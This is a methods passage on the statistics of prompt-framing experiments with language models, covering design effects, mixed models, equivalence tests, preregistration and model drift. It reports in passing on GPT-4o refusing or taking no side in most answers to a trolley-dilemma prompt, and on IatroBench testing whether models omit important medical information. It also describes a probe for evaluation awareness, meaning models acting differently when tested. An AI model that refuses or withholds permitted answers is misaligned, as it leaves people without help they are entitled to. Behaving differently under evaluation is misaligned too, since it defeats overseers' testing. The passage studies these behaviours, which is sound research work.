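A large number of runs can produce a seemingly precise estimate and still reveal little about a model's moral views, as a replication of a study of moral dilemmas shows. In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that a reasoning model from OpenAI gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. They used the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever saves several people and kills one, and the footbridge dilemma, in which saving them requires pushing someone to his death. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, sent their prompts 1,000 times each to four OpenAI models. In 30.3% of its answers, GPT-4o said the user should pull the lever. If the 1,000 answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 33%.

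Himmelreich then tested the original prompt and three variants, with 100 requests for each. The table gives the share of utilitarian answers for three of the eight combinations of model and dilemma.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, trolley | GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | o3-mini, footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("Should I…?") | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 0% | 2% |
| Dilemma described, not just named | 100% | 0% | 71% |
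| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 92% | 53% |

Repeating the original prompt more times would have measured its rate even more precisely but would not have revealed the 99%. GPT-4o refused or took no clear side in 69% of its answers to the original trolley prompt, so the low rate didn't reflect a moral objection to pulling the lever.

Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice in "Should I…?". But the version that described the dilemma apparently kept that question and got 100%, so the request can't be the whole explanation. He also calls the variants semantically equivalent, which is doubtful for the last one. An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, and GPT-4o-mini's footbridge answers are consistent with the view that pushing is permissible but inadvisable. The replication still shows that the original result was specific to one prompt, though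 some of the variation comes from asking a different question.

### The design effect

The cost of having few wordings can be calculated. When observations come in equal groups, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor called the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (M - 1)\rho$$

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the design effect as $1 + (M - 1)\rho$, where $M$ is the number of observations in each group and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Suppose one condition of the invoice experiment has 3 wordings with 1,000 runs each and an intraclass correlation of 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.02 = 20.98, so the 3,000 runs carry as much information as about 143 independent runs (3,000 / 20.98).

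A correlation as small as 0.02 can reflect meaningful differences between wordings. If the average alert rate is 30%, the variance of a single outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and 2% of that corresponds to a standard deviation between wordings of 6.5 percentage points. Many of the wordings in earlier examples differed by more than that.

| Wordings | Runs per wording | Total runs | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
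|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 20.98 | 143 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 200.98 | 149 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 2.98 | 1,007 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1.18 | 2,542 |

With three wordings, the last column cannot exceed 3 / 0.02 = 150, no matter how many runs the experimenter adds. Spreading the same 3,000 runs over 30 wordings gives seven times as much information without using more computing, but someone has to write the additional wordings.

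Even 143 is too optimistic if the experimenter doesn't already know how much the alert rate varies between wordings. Treating all 3,000 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of ±1.6 points around the alert rate, and treating them as 143 independent runs gives ±7.5. Estimating the variation from the three wordings raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 4.30, as it did for Arslan's gaps, and widens the interval to ±16.5.

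### More runs, invoices or wordings

For a fixed pair of prompts, the choice is between more invoices and more runs of each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score over $n$ questions, each answered $K$ times, into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

$\text{Var}(x)$ reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ how much answers to the same question vary. Extra answers per question reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, giving each question two answers instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and adding more answers can't cut it by more than two thirds in total.

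Questions can also come in groups, such as several about the same passage. On the DROP reading test, accounting for this grouping tripled Miller's standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

Miller recommends comparing two conditions question by question, which removes the differences in difficulty that they share. The number of questions needed to detect an average difference of $\delta$ is then

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

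where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true difference between questions, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the run-to-run variances. For 80% power at the 5% level, the two $z$ values are 0.84 and 1.96.

Suppose the effect of prompt B varies between invoices with a standard deviation of 14 points ($\omega^2$ = 0.02), and the run-to-run variance is 0.15 under each prompt. To detect a 5-point effect, the experimenter needs about 1,000 invoices with one run per prompt, 250 with five or 110 with twenty. One run per prompt takes 2,000 runs in total and twenty takes 4,400, so repeating runs makes sense mainly when realistic invoices are harder to obtain than computing time.

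Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove the noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. If a model makes a yes-or-no decision in one word and picks "yes" 51% of the time, it will pick "yes" every time at temperature zero.

None of these calculations includes the variation between wordings. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much that variation matters for a test that reads evaluation awareness from a model's internal activity. The test compares prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six prompts of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical. Across four Qwen models, the correlation between the test's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on which pair was used.

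He then calculated a reliability coefficient, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order whatever prompts and test items are used. With one pair of prompts it was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. Even under a generous assumption about how much the models really differ, reaching a conventional reliability of 0.80 would take about nine pairs of prompts.

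These figures come from four models and concern their internal activity, so they don't establish how many wordings an invoice experiment needs. Adding items barely helped because the models reacted differently to different prompts.

An experimenter needs several runs of each prompt wording to measure how much the wordings' effects differ, because a single answer mixes the effect of the prompt with random variation between runs, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes.

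### A mixed model for the invoices

A logistic mixed model can account for invoices and wordings together. Let $p_{iw}$ be the probability of an alert on faulty invoice $i$ under wording $w$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{iw}}{1 - p_{iw}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F_w + u_i + s_i F_w + v_w$$

- $\beta_0$ is the log-odds of an alert for a typical invoice and a typical tool wording.
- $F_w$ is 1 if the wording belongs to the agency framing and 0 if it belongs to the tool framing, so $\beta_1$ is the effect of the framing.
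- $u_i$ is how much more readily the agent sends an alert about invoice $i$ than about a typical one, for instance because the fault is obvious.
- $s_i$ is how much the effect of the framing on invoice $i$ differs from the typical effect.
- $v_w$ is how far wording $w$ departs from the average wording of its framing.

The last three are random effects. The model treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates the spread of each distribution. Runs have no term of their own because each run is an independent draw that comes out "alert" with probability $p_{iw}$. If the effect of a wording differs between invoices, the experimenter can add a random effect for each combination of wording and invoice.

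Suppose $\beta_0$ is −1.39 and $\beta_1$ is 0.54. For a typical invoice, the alert rate is 20% under a tool wording and 30% under an agency wording. For an invoice with a more obvious fault ($u_i = 1$), the rate rises from 40% to 54%, and for one with a very subtle fault ($u_i = -2$), from 3% to 5%. The same $\beta_1$ gives effects of about 10, 14 and 2 points, so the experimenter should report the average effect in points as well as the coefficient.

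When the data include sound invoices, the statistical model also needs a term for whether the invoice is faulty and an interaction between that term and the framing. The interaction measures how much more the framing raises the odds of an alert for faulty invoices than for sound ones.

The alternative is an ordinary regression with cluster-robust standard errors. The experimenter groups the data into clusters, for example by wording, and the method estimates uncertainty from how far whole clusters depart from the regression's predictions. It allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster and assumes only that different clusters are independent. A random-effects model makes stronger assumptions about how observations in the same cluster are related. MacKinnon and colleagues point out that such assumptions defeat the purpose of cluster-robust standard errors, which are meant to work without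 them.

The mixed model suits a framing study better because it estimates how much results vary between wordings, which is a result in itself, and accounts for variation from both invoices and wordings. Clustering by wording alone ignores that the same invoices appear under every wording. But a mixed model may fail to converge, meaning that the software can't find stable estimates. This happened in parts of *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, which used a simpler analysis preregistered for that case.

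### When there are only a few wordings

Neither method works well with three wordings per framing. Cluster-robust tests are reliable with many clusters, but with few they may give false positives far more often than the nominal 5%. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend adding a bootstrap test, which compares the result with those from many artificial datasets made by altering the residuals of whole clusters. A mixed model must estimate the spread of $v_w$ from only a few values.

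With three wordings per framing, a permutation test on the wordings can't reach significance at the 5% level, however many runs the experiment has. Suppose every agency wording produces more alerts than every tool wording, the clearest possible result. If the framing had no effect, the labels "agency" and "tool" would be arbitrary, and there are 20 ways to assign the "agency" label to three of the six wordings. Two of these separate the two groups completely, one in each direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The smallest possible p-value is 0.03 with four wordings per framing and 0.008 with five.

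A small number of invoices can also make the usual confidence interval too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that the usual 95% interval for a proportion contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Clustered intervals were also too narrow. If an agent raises no false alarms on 40 sound invoices, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 0% to about 9%.

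### Comparing several models

With two or three language models, it is usually best to estimate the framing's effect in each and limit the conclusion to those models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and judged that too few to estimate how much models vary in general. With dozens of models, the experimenter could treat them as a sample, as with wordings. A multilevel model would then pull the less certain estimates towards the average, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as partial pooling.

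Analyzing each language model separately can't show that a framing affects one more than another. Suppose the effect is 8 points in the first model and 4 in the second, each with a standard error of 3. Only the first effect is statistically significant. But the difference between them is 4 points, with a standard error of 4.2 if the estimates are independent, so it could easily be chance. To test the difference, the experimenter should fit a single statistical model to all the data, with an interaction between framing and language model. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) did this in a study of how repetition changes ratings of statements, then used the same fit to estimate the effect in each language model.

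Detecting an interaction takes much more data than detecting a main effect of the same size. In the experiment that crossed agency with ethics, the main effect of agency was the average of two differences and the interaction was the gap between them. The gap has twice the standard error of the average, so it needs four times as much data. If variation between wordings is the main source of uncertainty, it needs four times as many wordings.

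### Many tests in one study

A framing study with four outcomes and five models has 20 possible tests. If the framing does nothing and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%.

The Holm–Bonferroni method keeps the chance of at least one false positive across several tests at 5% or below. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. For p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the first three limits are 0.0125, 0.0167 and 0.025. The first two results pass and the third fails, although 0.03 would have been significant if it were the only test. Choosing a single primary outcome in advance makes most of this correction unnecessary.

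### Evidence for no effect

A non-significant result doesn't show that a framing has no effect, because a small experiment would often miss a real one. Before claiming that any effect is too small to matter, the experimenter has to decide how large an effect would matter. If the company wouldn't change its prompt for fewer than 5 extra alerts per 100 faulty invoices, the smallest effect of interest is 5 percentage points.

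An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects as large as the smallest effect of interest, here 5 points in either direction. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against an effect of +5 points or more and one against −5 or less. Both are significant at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. With an estimate of 1 point and a standard error of 1.5, that interval runs from −1.5 to 3.5, so the experimenter can reject any effect as large as 5 points. If the smallest effect of interest were 3 points, the same data would be inconclusive.

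Using runs as the unit of analysis can produce false claims of equivalence as well as false discoveries. Two conditions like the one in the design-effect example, each with 3 wordings and 3,000 runs, might have alert rates that differ by 1 point. If the experimenter treats the runs as independent, the 90% interval is −0.9 to 2.9 points, and the framing seems to have no practical effect. If the interval allows for variation between wordings, it is about −11 to 13 points, which excludes neither a large benefit nor a large harm. The same applies to Arslan's failed prediction, since those intervals covered only three texts.

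### What to fix before the experiment

An experimenter who can choose the wordings, outcome and analysis after seeing results can nearly always find an effect. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrated this with anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying details such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse.

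Preregistration means publicly committing to the plan before collecting the data. Here is what it might contain for the invoice experiment:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The exact text of ten wordings per framing, plus the invoices and tool descriptions |
| Model and settings | Version, temperature, length limit and number of retries |
| Primary outcome | Rate of delivered alerts on faulty invoices minus the rate on sound ones |
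| Exclusions | None, and a refusal counts as no alert |
| Unit of analysis | The wording |
| Smallest effect of interest | 5 points |
| Stopping rule | Stop after five runs of every combination, whatever the results |
| Fallback | If the mixed model doesn't converge, compare the average for each wording with a t-test |
| Pilot history | Every wording and model tried so far, and what changed as a result |

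The pilot history matters because prompts usually go through many drafts. Trying 15 wordings and registering the one that worked best isn't dishonest, but it makes the registered test weaker evidence than it appears. Pilot results shouldn't count towards the final estimate.

Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes unreported searching easier, so the commitment matters more. That seems right, but it doesn't address the related worry that a researcher could secretly run the whole experiment before registering it. Vaccaro's template requires a statement that data collection hasn't begun, but she concedes that dishonest researchers can lie.

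Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to make p-hacking much harder. Researchers develop the procedure on current models, register it with a list of eligible model families, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't tune their prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register.

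Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where there was no real effect. In one, models classified peer reviews from 2020 as written by humans or AI, and in the other they judged which of two days' food had fewer calories. Some of the 11 configurations produced a false effect. When the researchers repeated those configurations on the next model released, the false effect disappeared in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. In their own preregistered test, it disappeared in six of seven cases.

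About a quarter of the false effects therefore survived, and the six-of-seven result comes from a small sample on one new model. The method also changes the claim being tested. A responsibility framing might have a real effect on the model the company uses but not on its successor, and the test would then miss an effect that matters to the company. Failure on the next model is a fair reason to doubt a claim about language models in general.

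### A registered trial that counts runs

In *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, Hua (2026) registered a trial on whether language models exploit "moral wiggle room". The model plays a game in which it can find out for free how its choice will affect someone else, or stay ignorant and have an excuse to choose selfishly. It plays either with no added prompt or with one of several "reasoning frames", which are instructions for evaluating its options. The two registered behavioural outcomes are whether the model looks at the hidden payoffs and whether it makes the selfish choice when interests conflict.

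The registration describes the unit as "an independent agent run" and the treatment as not clustered. The planned sample is 40 runs for each combination of persona and condition, with 40 more if a stopping rule's criteria are met. Treating the runs as independent is reasonable for comparing two exact prompts in one game, since the runs are separate draws. But if each reasoning frame has only one wording, all its runs belong to one cluster. The trial could then show that a particular text changes how often the model looks at the payoffs, but not that the type of reasoning does. The trial's stated aim is broader still, which is to learn whether wiggle room depends on a need to protect one's self-image.

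The entry for the smallest detectable effect is blank. With 40 runs per condition and rates near 50%, a comparison of two conditions has 80% power only for differences of at least about 31 percentage points. With 80 runs per condition, that falls to about 22 points. A non-significant result would therefore not rule out quite large effects.

A rule that allows more runs after a first look at the data also needs a correction. If the experimenter tests at the 5% level after 40 runs and again after 80, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. Testing at about 2.9% each time keeps the overall chance at 5%.

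The registry dates its records, so readers can check the order of events. Hua added a study with human players in March 2026 and dated the additions. The final version of the original analysis plan was uploaded on 1 February, six days after the listed start of the trial. The listed start may have been only a planned date, but the records don't establish that the analysis plan came before the data.

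### Models that change during the experiment

GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers to the original trolley prompt 30.3% of the time on 5 March 2026, but only 14% of the time on 14 March. The prompt, settings and named version of the model were the same, and the drop is much too large to be chance. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which work outside the model, but can't confirm it. He hadn't recorded the system fingerprint, a code OpenAI returns with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it.

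If the invoice experimenter had run prompt A on the first date and prompt B on the second, a drop like this would have looked like an effect of the framing. Experimenters can avoid this by interleaving the conditions, running each invoice under every prompt within a short time and in random order. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a preregistered study of speech transcription, ran its three conditions within about 90 seconds of each other for each piece of audio, but always in the same order, so an effect of order could still have biased the comparison.

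If the provider changes the model partway through an experiment, interleaving the framings keeps the change from biasing the comparison between them. The estimated effect is still an average over two systems, though, and the framing may have worked in only one of them. The experimenter can check this by adding date and its interaction with framing to the mixed-effects model.

The log should include the model version requested, the version and fingerprint returned, the time, the settings and the random seed. For an open-weight model, it should identify the exact parameter file. A seed alone doesn't guarantee the same output from a served model, as the rerun in *Read and Ignore* suggested. Small software details also matter. Noël reconstructed the evaluation-awareness test in 12 ways that all fitted its published description but differed in details such as how the prompt file marked the end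 of a line. The choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other factor.

### Transcripts and deviations

Released code lets other researchers rerun an experiment, but a served model may have changed or disappeared by then. Complete transcripts preserve what the model did, so others can apply a different scoring rule, look for refusals that the software misread, or check whether one wording produced most of the effect. The transcription study recorded only the length of each prompt, not its text, and lists this among its mistakes.

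Few experiments go exactly to plan, so the report should list every departure and, where possible, give the result both ways. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out important medical information, has a table that compares each registered analysis with the one it ran. For its first hypothesis, it had registered a test on scenario averages that excluded empty replies, but it ran the test on individual replies and gave GPT-5.2's empty replies a harm score. Under the registered plan, five of the six models passed the test and GPT-5.2 didn't (p = 0.08). The table shows that GPT-5.2's result depends on these changes, but not which of them affected it, because they were made together.

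*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) registered a stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation means that every claim is reported as descriptive rather than confirmed. Its fourth study had one deviation, so the paper gives no verdict on that study's hypotheses. The rule treats trivial and serious deviations alike, but it spares researchers from judging how much their own deviations matter. For most framing studies, reporting both the registered analysis and the changed one is probably more informative.

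A preregistered plan may also contain an error. The preregistration for *What Is This Memory Useful For?* gave the wrong sign for the relation between one effect and an interaction. The researchers left it unchanged and reported the correct sign in the paper.
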